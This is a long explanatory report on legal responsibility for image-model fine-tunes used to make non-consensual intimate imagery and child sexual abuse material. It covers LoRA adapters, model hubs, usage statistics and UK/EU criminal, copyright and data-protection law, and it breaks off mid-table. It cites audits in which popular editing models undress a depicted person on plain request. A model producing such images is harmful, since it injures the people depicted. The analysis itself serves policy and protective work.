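# Legal responsibility for harmful fine-tunes hosted on model sharing platforms

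## What is a harmful fine-tune, and who handles it on its way to a victim?

A fine-tune is an AI model made by training an existing model further on new data. Most fine-tunes are harmless; people adapt image models to imitate woodcuts or draw emoji. But the same technique lets a person adapt a published image model to produce sexual images of children, or of someone who never agreed to appear in them. That person can then upload the result to a website where others can download or run it. Responsibility for such a model could fall on the company that published the original, the person who adapted it, the website, or whoever uses it, and legal systems divide it differently.

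Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, note that some writers mean only the making of such images, while their own term also covers sharing them and threatening to do either. The difference matters because a law against sharing does not cover someone who makes an image and keeps it. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes synthetic material where the law covers it, and a generated sexual image of a real child is both NCII and CSAM. These terms replaced the older phrases "deepfake pornography" and "child pornography" after campaigners objected that "pornography" suggests consent, though some statutes still use "child pornography".

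A harmful fine-tune, then, is one that people use, or will predictably use, to produce NCII or CSAM. That covers files of rather different character. One person may train a model on explicit pictures and advertise it accordingly. Another may upload a model that renders one woman's face accurately and say nothing about sex. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, trace generated NCII to a combination of two abilities, producing sexual content and depicting an identifiable individual. The base model may supply the first and the fine-tune only the second, so a file can be essential to the abuse without having any sexual material behind it. (Whether such a file is itself unlawful is a separate and harder question.)

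### How a small file changes a large model

Image models such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux turn a typed description into a picture. In training, the model is given images with noise added to them and learns to remove the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the description. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, often billions of numbers arranged in large tables. Anyone with the weights file can run the model and alter it.

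Some developers keep that file to themselves. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can filter both the requests and the responses. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. As Hawkins and colleagues describe it, users can then run and modify the model on a local device without the developer's oversight, and filters often fail there because users can leave them out.

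The model that somebody starts from is the base model. To make it better at drawing livestock (the example is theirs) a person would train it further on a set of cow pictures. Done in the straightforward way, this changes every weight and yields a second file as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method for language models, low-rank adaptation, which image-model users later took up. It leaves the base model's weights alone and learns a correction to them:

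W′ = W + BA

Here W is one table of weights in the base model, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is the table after adaptation. B is a tall, thin table with d rows and only r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows and k columns. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same shape as W, so the two can be added number by number. Training adjusts only B and A.

The saving comes from the shape. A column of three numbers multiplied by a row of three numbers fills a grid of nine, so six stored numbers do the work of nine. At realistic sizes the gap is enormous. Take a table 4,096 numbers wide and 4,096 high, with r = 8, the figures that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as its example:

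- The full table holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.
- B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers.

The adapter has one number for every 256 in the table, or about 0.4 percent. The share across a whole model can be smaller, since people often adapt only some of the tables. Hu and colleagues adapted two tables in each layer of GPT-3, whose tables are 12,288 wide, with r set to 4. Each layer holds roughly 12 × 12,288² weights and the adapter adds 4 × 4 × 12,288, or about one for every 9,200. The size on disk shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, about the size of ten phone photographs.

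This saving limits the forms that a grid built from B and A can take. The method relies on a new task requiring only a simple change. This usually held in the original experiments, where adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on most of the language tests.

The resulting file, a LoRA adapter, does nothing without its base model. For example, Hugging Face's *Krea 2 Emoji LoRA* page describes a repository that contains only a harmless 2026 adapter for making pictures in the style of 3D emoji. The software fetches the base model separately at startup. But anyone can add the adapter to the base model's weights once, save the result, W′, and upload a full-size model that runs without a separate adapter. The same change can therefore be distributed as a small adapter file or as a complete image generator, and a statute that refers to "systems" or "generators" may apply more clearly to one than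 the other.

Small files also make it cheaper to store many models. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes as adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. Unsurprisingly, most shared models of real people's likenesses are adapters. Hawkins and colleagues found that 80 percent of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, also carried the LoRA tag.

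### One adapter, five parties

In a hypothetical case, a company (**the developer**) trains an image model and publishes its weights. A hobbyist (**the maker**) collects photographs of a woman who is not a public figure and trains an adapter on them. The maker uploads the adapter to a model hub, a site where people post models for others to download or run. The company that operates the hub is **the host**. Someone the maker doesn't know (**the user**) downloads the adapter and the base model and uses them to make sexual images of the woman. She is **the victim**, and she has had no dealings with the other four.

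This scenario is realistic. One person whose likeness Hawkins and colleagues found among the "Celebrity" models had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. It is also realistic for the maker and the user to be different people. Butler (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied online communities that trade in this material and found that technically skilled members shared adapters in one place, while less skilled people elsewhere passed around links to ready-made commercial apps. Sometimes the maker and the user are the same person, so one defendant has done both things.

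In the example, the user generates the images on their own computer, and neither the developer nor the host sees them. The victim may never learn that the images exist unless the user shares them.

This example leaves out much of the technology behind generated NCII. Ding and colleagues sort that technology into eleven categories, including training datasets, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, cloud services and payment processors, and someone could intervene at each. Nudification tools cause the same harm in a different way, by turning an ordinary photograph into a nude or sexual image. The user doesn't need an adapter of the victim, because a single uploaded photograph supplies the likeness. Whoever built and runs the tool takes over much of what the maker and the host do in the example.

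### What the host actually does

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, treat uploading by third parties as the defining feature of model sharing platforms, but platforms differ a lot in what they do with a model once it is uploaded. Three activities matter for liability, and a single company may do all three.

The simplest service a host can provide is storing a file for download. When Gorwa and Veale compared a dozen or so sites in November 2023, the software platform GitHub and Google's Kaggle Models let users upload models but not run them on the site. Such a host has the file, its name, its description and any sample pictures the maker attached, but learns nothing about what happens after the download.

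A host can also run the model for visitors, which is called hosted inference. The host's computers make the image, and the user needs only a browser. On Hugging Face, the largest general-purpose hub, visitors can run models through Spaces, which the *Hub documentation* describes as small web applications that users build and the company hosts. According to the *Spaces ZeroGPU* page, the company also offers processors to run them, with a free allowance for ordinary accounts. Model pages may also have a box for trying out the model. According to the *Widgets* page, outside firms supply the computing for that box and decide which models to serve, so a sixth party can be involved without the visitor noticing.

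An early dispute shows that a platform can store a model without running it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded a text model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale recount that the company's chief executive first suggested the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features for trying it in the browser and deploying it with one click. Hugging Face would then have kept storing the file but not run it. In the end, its staff blocked access to the model altogether.

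Pressure on hosted inference has grown over intimate images. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, reports that seven of the nine leading models undressed a computer-generated person on request. Two days after the audit's release, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked the company in a letter what review it applied before such a Space, or any other hosted third-party tool, went public. That question makes most sense for a host that runs the tool. Ding and colleagues' map classes hubs as supporting infrastructure, a step removed from the creation of images, but a hub that generates the picture on its own hardware seems to belong under creation as well.

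The remaining activity is operating a market. Search, tags and rankings bring makers and users together, and some hubs add payments. Civitai's "bounties" are the best-studied case. As *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) explains, a user posts a description of what they want, often with example pictures, and offers a sum in Buzz, a virtual currency that sold at 1,000 to the dollar. Other users compete to fill the request, which may be for an image or an adapter, and the requester rewards one or more of them. Most bounties had nothing to do with real people, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one for a private person with no significant public presence online. That bounty closely matches the invented case, except that it starts with a customer's request.

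Civitai banned content based on real people's likenesses in 2025, so its rules no longer allow these bounties, but the market around them still exists. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) list image search, "Creator Services" and an expanded Training Studio among the site's additions in November 2026. A host that provides training tools also takes part in making fine-tunes.

### Crimes, lawsuits and regulatory duties

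A party can "answer in law" through criminal liability, civil liability or regulatory duties. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and a court may impose a fine or prison. The standard of proof is high, and for serious offenses the prosecution must usually prove a state of mind as well as the act. In a civil case, someone, most often the injured person, sues for compensation or for an order to stop. Public bodies can sue too. Ding and colleagues recount that San Francisco's city attorney brought a case against 16 nudification websites in August 2024. Regulatory duties are obligations that a statute places in advance on a class of businesses, such as assessing a product before sale or removing reported images within a deadline. A regulator enforces them with orders and fines, sometimes before anyone has been harmed.

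Knowledge and purpose matter in criminal law, civil law and regulation, but in different ways. In criminal law they often determine whether someone is guilty. Two makers could produce nearly identical adapters of the same woman, one for her own film project with her agreement and the other to supply sexual images of her, and only the second maker's conduct should concern a criminal court. Civil law also punishes deliberate wrongs, but a negligence claim can succeed against someone who meant no harm, if a reasonable person in that position would have foreseen the harm and taken more care. In regulation, purpose may decide whether a rule covers a product at all, and a deadline for acting often runs from the moment someone learns of a problem. Gorwa and Veale write that a host's liability for what users upload typically depends on a failure of "notice-and-takedown", meaning that somebody reported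 the material and the host left it up.

Purpose is hard to prove from a file. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders disguise what their models are for to stay within a site's terms of service, so an innocent description is weak evidence of an innocent purpose. In the example, the images make the user's purpose plain, but the maker's has to be inferred from the choice of photographs, the tags and perhaps messages to other users.

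What the host knows depends heavily on what it does. If it only stores the adapter, it may have no idea who the woman is until she complains. If it runs the model, it can record requests and inspect results. AI Forensics, for example, set up its own Space for the audit and found that 73 percent of the requests it monitored were sexual. If the host runs a market in commissions, a customer may have typed the person's name on the host's own page before the adapter existed.

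The developer's responsibility is the hardest to determine. It can foresee that some people will train such adapters on its weights, but it will probably never hear of this one. Its liability therefore depends largely on whether the law considers knowledge of the particular abuse or precautions in general. A 2025 Arkansas statute, which Ding and colleagues quote, takes the second approach. It allows the state's attorney general to sue the provider or developer of an image generator that produced unlawful deepfakes if it lacked "reasonable safeguards" against producing them.

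## How many harmful fine-tunes are shared, and what are they used for?

Researchers have counted tens of thousands of downloadable models of real people, but nobody has a reliable count of the harmful ones. A model of a particular actress could be used to make a fan poster or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and download records don't show which. So researchers rely on tags and file names, paid requests, the text people type into editing tools, and the illegal images that analysts find online.

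Their figures also combine two problems: adapters built to depict one named person, like the hobbyist's adapter of the woman in the earlier example, and general editing models that will undress anyone in a photograph. A host can often find an adapter of a named person by searching for that person's name. A general editing model has no particular victim until a user supplies a picture, and other people use the same model to restore old photographs or remove a background.

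### Adapters of named people

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December.

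Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached nearly the same number by a different method. Their January 2025 data cover 231,252 models on Civitai. A "person of interest" flag, which marks likenesses of real people, appeared on 33,804 adapters, about 15 percent of all adapters on the site. The two counts presumably include many of the same files, so adding them would count those files twice. Their agreement makes it less likely that careless tagging produced either one. Both counts predate Civitai's 2025 ban on such models, after which users re-uploaded some of them elsewhere, so neither measures what is available now.

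The often-quoted finding that 96 percent of these models target women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues took 15,349 reasonably popular models from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, and labeled each by hand from its name and description. They judged that 2,083 depicted a real person, 2,008 of them women. Civitai hosted about nine in ten of these models, though the researchers used different popularity thresholds for the two sites.

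To identify these people, Wagner and Cetinic gave three language models the name attached to each adapter. They kept an answer only if at least two models agreed on the person and country and all three agreed on gender, which left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group, and among women adult performers came second. Language models can only recognize people with a public record, so this count would miss private people like the woman in the example, and the total number of people is unknown.

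The evidence on what people do with these adapters is much weaker. About 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", while only 77 models were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). In the hand-labeled sample, 257 of the 2,083 models of real people had names that signaled sexual use, usually because the person performs in adult films. These low numbers may partly reflect uploaders disguising their purpose, since Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people. But a "sexy" tag does not necessarily mean nudity, and Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons. The share of models used for NCII could be a modest minority or a large majority.

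The 14.9 million downloads don't measure the number of victims or images, because one collector may download fifty adapters and never run them, while another may make thousands of pictures with a single adapter.

Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" model. Half of them had uploaded just one, while one account had uploaded 975. Tips for all these models totaled roughly $1,500, so tips can hardly explain why people made them.

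Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of NSFW images posted to Civitai rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024, in a collection of more than 40 million. This widely repeated figure needs care because it counts sexual and other mature content, most of which may not depict real people. In at least part of their analysis, NSFW means anything above the site's mildest rating, and the next rating up includes revealing clothing and violence. The ratings also come partly from automated classifiers, which wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men.

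### What customers ask for

Paid requests show demand more directly, because customers have to write down what they want. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests, called bounties, posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62 percent asked for a LoRA adapter, which the customer can reuse, and 30 percent asked for finished images. Of all the bounties, 48 percent were NSFW, and the weekly share passed 50 percent in September 2024.

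Requests for real people were a much smaller part of this market. The researchers confirmed 323, about one bounty in fifteen, and 289 of these were for women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly explicit. The average recorded payment was $6.00 for an NSFW bounty and $5.30 for any other, although comments on the site suggest that some customers also paid privately.

The figure of 24 is probably too low. The language model that sorted the bounties rejected very explicit images, so the researchers could screen only the title and description of bounties with explicit sample pictures. They would have missed a request that identified a real woman only through its pictures. More importantly, a customer who wants an adapter for making NCII need only ask for a good likeness, since the base model may already be able to generate the sexual content.

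In four bounties, the requester addressed consent by claiming to be the person depicted or that person's spouse. Such claims are hard to check, and in one case the requester made the claim only after other users questioned the ethics of the request.

### Editing models that undress anyone

The number of harmful fine-tunes is a poor measure of the harm from general tools, because one file can affect any number of people. Among the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai, Wagner and Cetinic found one whose name referred directly to undressing people. It had more than 360,000 downloads, while the average "Celebrity" model had about 430.

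AI Forensics instead ran three tests on Hugging Face Spaces in the summer of 2026 to examine how such tools behave and what people ask of them.

The first was a code review in which AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks and used a language model to review the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent contained a check on the finished image, and none checked the user's text or uploaded picture. The few checks it found mostly came from a filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, which blocks explicit images but can't detect whether the person shown consented. AI Forensics doesn't report how many image and video Spaces it reviewed. The review covered only code written for each Space, so it would have missed any safeguards in the underlying model or in outside services the Space uses.

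AI Forensics therefore tested the models directly, and as mentioned earlier, seven of nine undressed a computer-generated person. It gave one plainly worded request to each of the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. The test was small, but it used no tricks to get around safeguards, so it shows that the ability is common among popular editing models. If a base model will do this as published, a user can make NCII without a harmful fine-tune, and responsibility could then fall only on the developer, the host and the user.

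The third test looked at demand. AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, with no sexual branding, and logged what visitors submitted for a week. The Spaces never produced an image; every visitor got an error message. After removing duplicates, AI Forensics had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. It published percentages, which work out roughly as follows:

- About 790 submissions were sexual (73 percent of the total).
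- About 655 sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture (83 percent of the sexual requests, or 61 percent of the total).
- About 53 targeted a minor (6.7 percent of the sexual requests, or 5 percent of the total).

Women made up 95 percent of the people users tried to undress or sexualize. Only 3.6 percent of requests concerned someone recognizable, so a safeguard that blocks famous names or faces would have missed nearly all of the requests.

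These numbers aren't a count of attempted NCII. AI Forensics says it doesn't know how many of the pictured people were real, and undressing an invented adult has no identifiable victim. Some visitors may also have uploaded pictures of themselves.

The classification adds another uncertainty. A language model, Google's Gemma 4, sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand but published no error rate. That matters most for the smallest category. If the model wrongly flagged just 2 percent of the sexual requests that involved adults, about 15 of the 53 requests said to target minors would be mistakes. (Cases that it missed would push the number the other way.)

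It is also unclear how many people made the 1,081 submissions. To protect privacy, AI Forensics recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so a few persistent visitors could account for a large share. Since every attempt failed, some visitors probably reworded their request and tried again.

AI Forensics calls its 73 percent a lower bound, because a Space that advertised nudity would attract more such requests. That seems right for Spaces that do advertise it. But the figure could be too high for ordinary editing Spaces, because people whose requests commercial apps have refused have more reason to try an unfamiliar free tool than people who just want to remove a background. The result shouldn't be extended to all of Hugging Face's 1.5 million Spaces, but a week of logs was enough to reveal a serious problem on the ones studied.

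When victims report images of themselves, there is no doubt that the person depicted exists. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives figures from Report Remove, a British service for children whose intimate images may be online. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports involving images that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The figures include older kinds of image editing and don't identify the tool used.

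### Child sexual abuse material

Public model hubs provide little evidence about CSAM. Hawkins and colleagues came across no Civitai model designed for photorealistic depictions of minors, and they note that people usually share such material in more restricted settings. However, Wagner and Cetinic found that among the site's 40,000 most downloaded files, about 5.6 percent of those with readable training captions included terms that typically refer to sexualized depictions of minors. Makers often caption images automatically with software whose vocabulary comes from an anime image board, so such a term may be present without anyone having typed it. The term is a good reason to inspect a file, but it doesn't establish what the file can produce.

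The main statistics count images instead of models. They come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. According to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), IWF analysts identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in the whole of 2025. The monthly rate therefore nearly tripled.

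IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos in 2025, up 14 percent on the year before, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that only 13 of the 2024 items were videos, compared with 3,443 in 2025. Still images therefore seem to have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again, while videos went from almost none to more than 40 percent of the total.

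AI-generated images were about 1 percent of the abuse images IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The real share may be higher. Analysts often recognize a picture as synthetic only because they already know the victim, so they could count a convincing picture of an unfamiliar child as a photograph.

The same annual figures break the images down by severity, sex and age, but not by the model that produced them, so nobody can use them to calculate how many came from a fine-tune. The IWF's knowledge of models comes from its analysts' observations, and both of the problems described above appear in those observations.

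Analysts have found subscription sites that offer a choice of models of individual children, some clearly based on known victims of abuse. IWF's *The horror and the heartbreak* describes an adapter of one such victim that anyone could download for free. Makers had trained adapters of this kind on collections of abuse images that analysts had spent years trying to remove. Those images are records of crimes, whereas a celebrity adapter may need only publicity photographs.

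Other offenders rely on general models. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) quotes a member of a dark web forum who was surprised at how few restrictions one model had and looked forward to its editing version and to other people's fine-tunes. The IWF's analysts also report that single applications now do what used to require several tools and some technical skill. If offenders move to those applications, the number of specialized fine-tunes could fall while the number of images keeps rising.

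## Is the model file itself unlawful, or only the images it makes?

Most laws on abusive imagery apply to pictures. They clearly cover a user who generates a sexual image of a real child. It is less clear how they apply to an adapter that nobody has run yet, since the file contains only tables of numbers.

Gorwa and Veale describe models as both content and tools. As content, a model holds some of the material it learned from, so having the model may be like having the material. As a tool, it is closer to a camera, and what matters is how people use it. Data protection law suggests a third category, because an adapter that reproduces one woman's face may be information about her. Gorwa and Veale discuss that law under content, but it has its own tests and remedies. A single file can fall into more than one category.

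### As a container of illegal images

According to Gorwa and Veale, a model can hold content in two senses. The first is memorization, which means the model can return part of its training data more or less intact. They cite research showing that GPT-J, an open-weight language model, memorized at least 1 percent of its training data. The second, looser sense is semantic reconstruction, which means the model can produce something that was not in the training data in that form, such as a person's voice speaking words they never recorded. A fake nude of the woman in the example is a reconstruction, since no such photograph exists.

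Gorwa and Veale find memorization an easier case than reconstruction, which they consider legally ambiguous. Compressing an illegal picture doesn't make it legal, so if a simple prompt makes the model reproduce the picture, hosting the model amounts to hosting the picture.

English law has wording that might cover both the model file and its images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 applies to indecent photographs of children and to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs. It also applies to stored data "capable of conversion" into either, a phrase that long predates image generators and was presumably meant for ordinary image files. Gorwa and Veale think a generative model would undoubtedly qualify under some conditions. They don't settle which ones, but in discussing the related law on intimate images they suggest three points at which a model might become equivalent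 to a picture: when it comes bundled with a prompt, when someone publicizes prompts that work, or as soon as it has the latent ability to produce the picture.

Read literally, the phrase covers an adapter that can produce such an image. The adapter's need for a base model doesn't exclude it, because a JPEG also needs a viewer. But a viewer adds nothing to the picture, and a JPEG gives the same image on every computer, whereas an adapter's output depends on the base model, the prompt and the starting noise. "Conversion" therefore describes displaying a JPEG much better than it describes generating an image with an adapter.

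The literal reading is also too broad. If being able to produce an indecent image of a child makes a model file an indecent pseudo-photograph, then every copy of a base model that could produce one is too. English courts treat downloading such an image as "making" it, so a great many people would have committed a serious offense by installing ordinary software. A court would try hard to find a narrower reading, especially as judges tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

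A narrower reading could still cover some adapters. The IWF describes cases in which people trained adapters on photographs of known abuse victims. If such an adapter were trained on 20 photographs and its file were 35 megabytes, it would have 1.75 megabytes for each photograph, which is more than many compressed photographs take up. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, at about 4 gigabytes for some 2 billion training images, had about two bytes per image. Having room for a picture doesn't prove that the file stores it, but training repeatedly on a handful of pictures makes close copying more likely. If a short prompt reliably returns a recognizable version of one of the original photographs, the comparison with a compressed file is strong.

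The case for treating the hobbyist's adapter as unlawful in itself is much weaker. Its training pictures were ordinary photographs of an adult, and the base model supplies the nudity, so nothing illegal could be recovered from the file. The same would be true of an adapter made from a child's school portraits, even if its maker intended to use it to produce abuse material.

### What two copyright courts found in the weights

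In November 2025 two courts decided whether a model's weights hold copies of the works used in training. Both were copyright cases, but an abuse prosecution would raise a similar factual question.

The High Court in London ruled first, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty, a picture agency, had sued over the training of Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped that part of the case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. The judge accepted that an intangible thing can be an "article" under the copyright statute. But she held that copying during training did not make Stable Diffusion an infringing copy, because the model stores none of Getty's works (quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts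 in its secondary copyright infringement claims*).

The law firm William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty didn't argue that the model stored its works. Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. The case is therefore weaker support than it sounds for the idea that weights never contain pictures.

A week later the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) decided a case between OpenAI and GEMA, the German music collecting society. The decision was published as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). With web search turned off, GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, for nine German songs, and got recognizable lyrics back. OpenAI replied that its models learn patterns and that users can provoke almost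 any output. To demonstrate, it gave the chatbot a thirteen-part riddle whose answers, put together, made lines from two of the songs.

The riddle did not help OpenAI because LG München I thought it far removed from GEMA's simple questions. The court also considered the lyrics too long and complex to have been produced by chance. It held that the models contained the lyrics even though nobody could identify where they were stored, and compared this to a type of JPEG file that spreads a picture's information throughout the file. Taylor Wessing (2025) translates the central finding as the lyrics being "reproducibly fixed in the models".

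The two seemingly opposed results were based on different evidence. Getty didn't try to show that its pictures were in the model, while GEMA showed that the model reproduced its lyrics on request. Both decisions are compatible with a rule that a model contains whatever people can get out of it without supplying it themselves.

Both sides appealed. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not be an actual copy. Tobitt reports that a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. If Getty's argument succeeds, a model file could be unlawful because of how someone made it, even when nothing can be recovered from it. A similar theory in abuse law would make any model trained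 on CSAM unlawful, whatever it produces.

In Germany, the OpenAI case was still under appeal in August, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The Munich court had again found memorization in July, when it ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court thinks Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, but that opinion concerns outputs and doesn't settle what a model's weights contain.

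Prosecutors could borrow the Munich court's method of proof, which was to give the model simple prompts and compare its output with the original. But few people could lawfully run this test for abuse material, because it could produce an illegal image. The court's legal conclusions are harder to apply here. Copyright infringement depends on whether the file contains a particular earlier work, whereas a pseudo-photograph can be illegal without any original. The court also relied on an EU directive that calls for a broad definition of reproduction, and courts don't normally read criminal statutes that broadly. And copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so an adapter could infringe the photographer's rights and not those of the woman in the example.

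The Getty judgment matters to hubs because the judge treated offering weights for download, and their download in the UK, as importation, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the web version of the model runs on servers abroad, so presumably nothing enters the country when someone uses it. A law against possessing or importing the file could therefore cover downloads but not hosted inference, which is easier for most people to use.

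### As a tool

If a model is a tool, it doesn't matter whether it contains a picture. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a platform could judge the model by its intended use, by misuse that has actually happened, or by what it could do. They compare these tests to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability, which requires neither intent nor knowledge.

Under an intent rule, liability for the adapter depends on why the hobbyist made it, which may be hard to prove if the file's description is neutral. Under a knowledge rule, the hobbyist's motives matter less, and the host has to act once the woman shows it what people are making with the adapter. The knowledge rule is easier to apply, but it helps her only after the abuse has begun.

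Strict liability for what a model can produce would be the simplest to prove, since an investigator could just test the file. But it would be far too broad for image models. The base model can supply the nudity, so the rule would ban an actor's adapter of himself along with the hobbyist's. It would also ban most of the editing models that AI Forensics tested.

Some laws already come close to making a model file itself unlawful. Gorwa and Veale point to British terrorism law, which covers information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone preparing an attack. They think a language model that can rephrase the gist of a terrorist manual would probably meet that standard. The offense has a defense of reasonable excuse, and most people have no need for such manuals. A similar rule for image generators would be much harder to justify because they have many millions of harmless uses.

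Owning or sharing a tool is normally lawful unless a specific offense covers it. Without such an offense, a prosecutor would have to use the general rules on assisting and encouraging crime to hold the hobbyist responsible for a user's crime, even though the two may never have spoken.

### As personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable living people, and the UK has kept a very similar law. Gorwa and Veale note that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and needn't be accurate. A fake nude of a real woman is therefore personal data about her.

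In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, considered whether the model is also personal data. In the Board's view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from it, and also very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

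Whether a large base model contains personal data must be assessed case by case, and experts disagree. A few months before the European Data Protection Board issued its opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data at all. But the Board says models designed to reproduce a particular individual can't be anonymous. Its example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it.

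An adapter trained on one woman's photographs to reproduce her face is hard to distinguish from that example. Surely a person is reasonably likely to download the base model it needs. The opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. Still, this classification fits the hobbyist's adapter best, whether or not anybody has a sexual purpose.

The hobbyist would then need a legal basis for training and publishing the adapter. The obvious one is consent, which must be specific and which the woman can withdraw. Posting holiday pictures on Instagram is not consent to an adapter, and agreeing to one for a friend's short film wouldn't cover publishing it on a public hub. The hobbyist could instead claim a legitimate interest that outweighs hers. That might work for a satirist depicting a prime minister, especially since national laws make allowances for art and journalism, but it is hard to imagine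 it working for sexual images of a private person.

Data protection law exempts purely personal or household activity. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption doesn't cover publishing information about people on a website open to anyone, so a hobbyist who uploads an adapter to a public hub loses it. The Court reads the exemption narrowly, and in *Ryneš* (2014) refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Even so, it may well cover someone who trains an adapter and keeps it at home. It may also cover a user who generates images in private, in which case data protection law wouldn't reach the person who made the images unless they shared them.

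The right to erasure is valuable once the adapter is public, because the woman can demand deletion without proving that anyone has made a sexual image. Her ground can be that the hobbyist had no legal basis for using her photographs, or that she has withdrawn her consent. The adapter is easy to delete because it is a separate file, whereas a base model that happened to learn her face has that information spread through its weights. The Board says regulators may order the deletion of an entire model if that is proportionate. Erasure won't retrieve copies that strangers have already downloaded.

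This approach also leaves out many victims and tools. An invented child has no data protection rights, and a general editing model isn't about any of the people whose photographs its users later upload. The GDPR may not apply to a hobbyist who lives outside Europe and has no business there.

### What this means for the hobbyist and the hub

If a court adopted the container view, the hobbyist would have committed no imagery offense by training the adapter on ordinary photographs. But someone who trained one on abuse photographs could be guilty of making another illegal image, as well as possessing the originals, and the hub could be guilty of distributing it. The 1978 Act has a defense for a distributor who hasn't seen the material and has no cause to suspect it, but a hub would struggle to use that defense after a warning from the IWF.

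Under data protection law, the hobbyist who publishes the model could face a deletion order, a fine or a compensation claim, but generally not prison. The hub would receive deletion requests, and would have further duties if it counts as a controller, meaning it decides why and how the data is used.

Legislators who want to punish the makers of abusive adapters are therefore better off defining the offense by what a file was made for, which at least separates two files that are technically almost identical. A ban based on contents would miss the many abusive adapters that contain nothing illegal, and a ban based on capability would also outlaw popular base models. The UK government took the purpose-based approach in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, with an offense covering anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, including information in electronic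 form. A prosecutor using it has to prove what somebody made the adapter for, but not that the adapter is a kind of photograph.

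## When is it a crime to make or supply an image generator built for abuse?

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains two offenses aimed at image generators. One covers generators of CSAM. The other, which the government added to the bill in February 2026, covers generators of "purported intimate images", meaning fake nude or sexual pictures of adults. Neither offense requires a prosecutor to show that anyone generated a picture.

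| | CSAM generators | Intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply |
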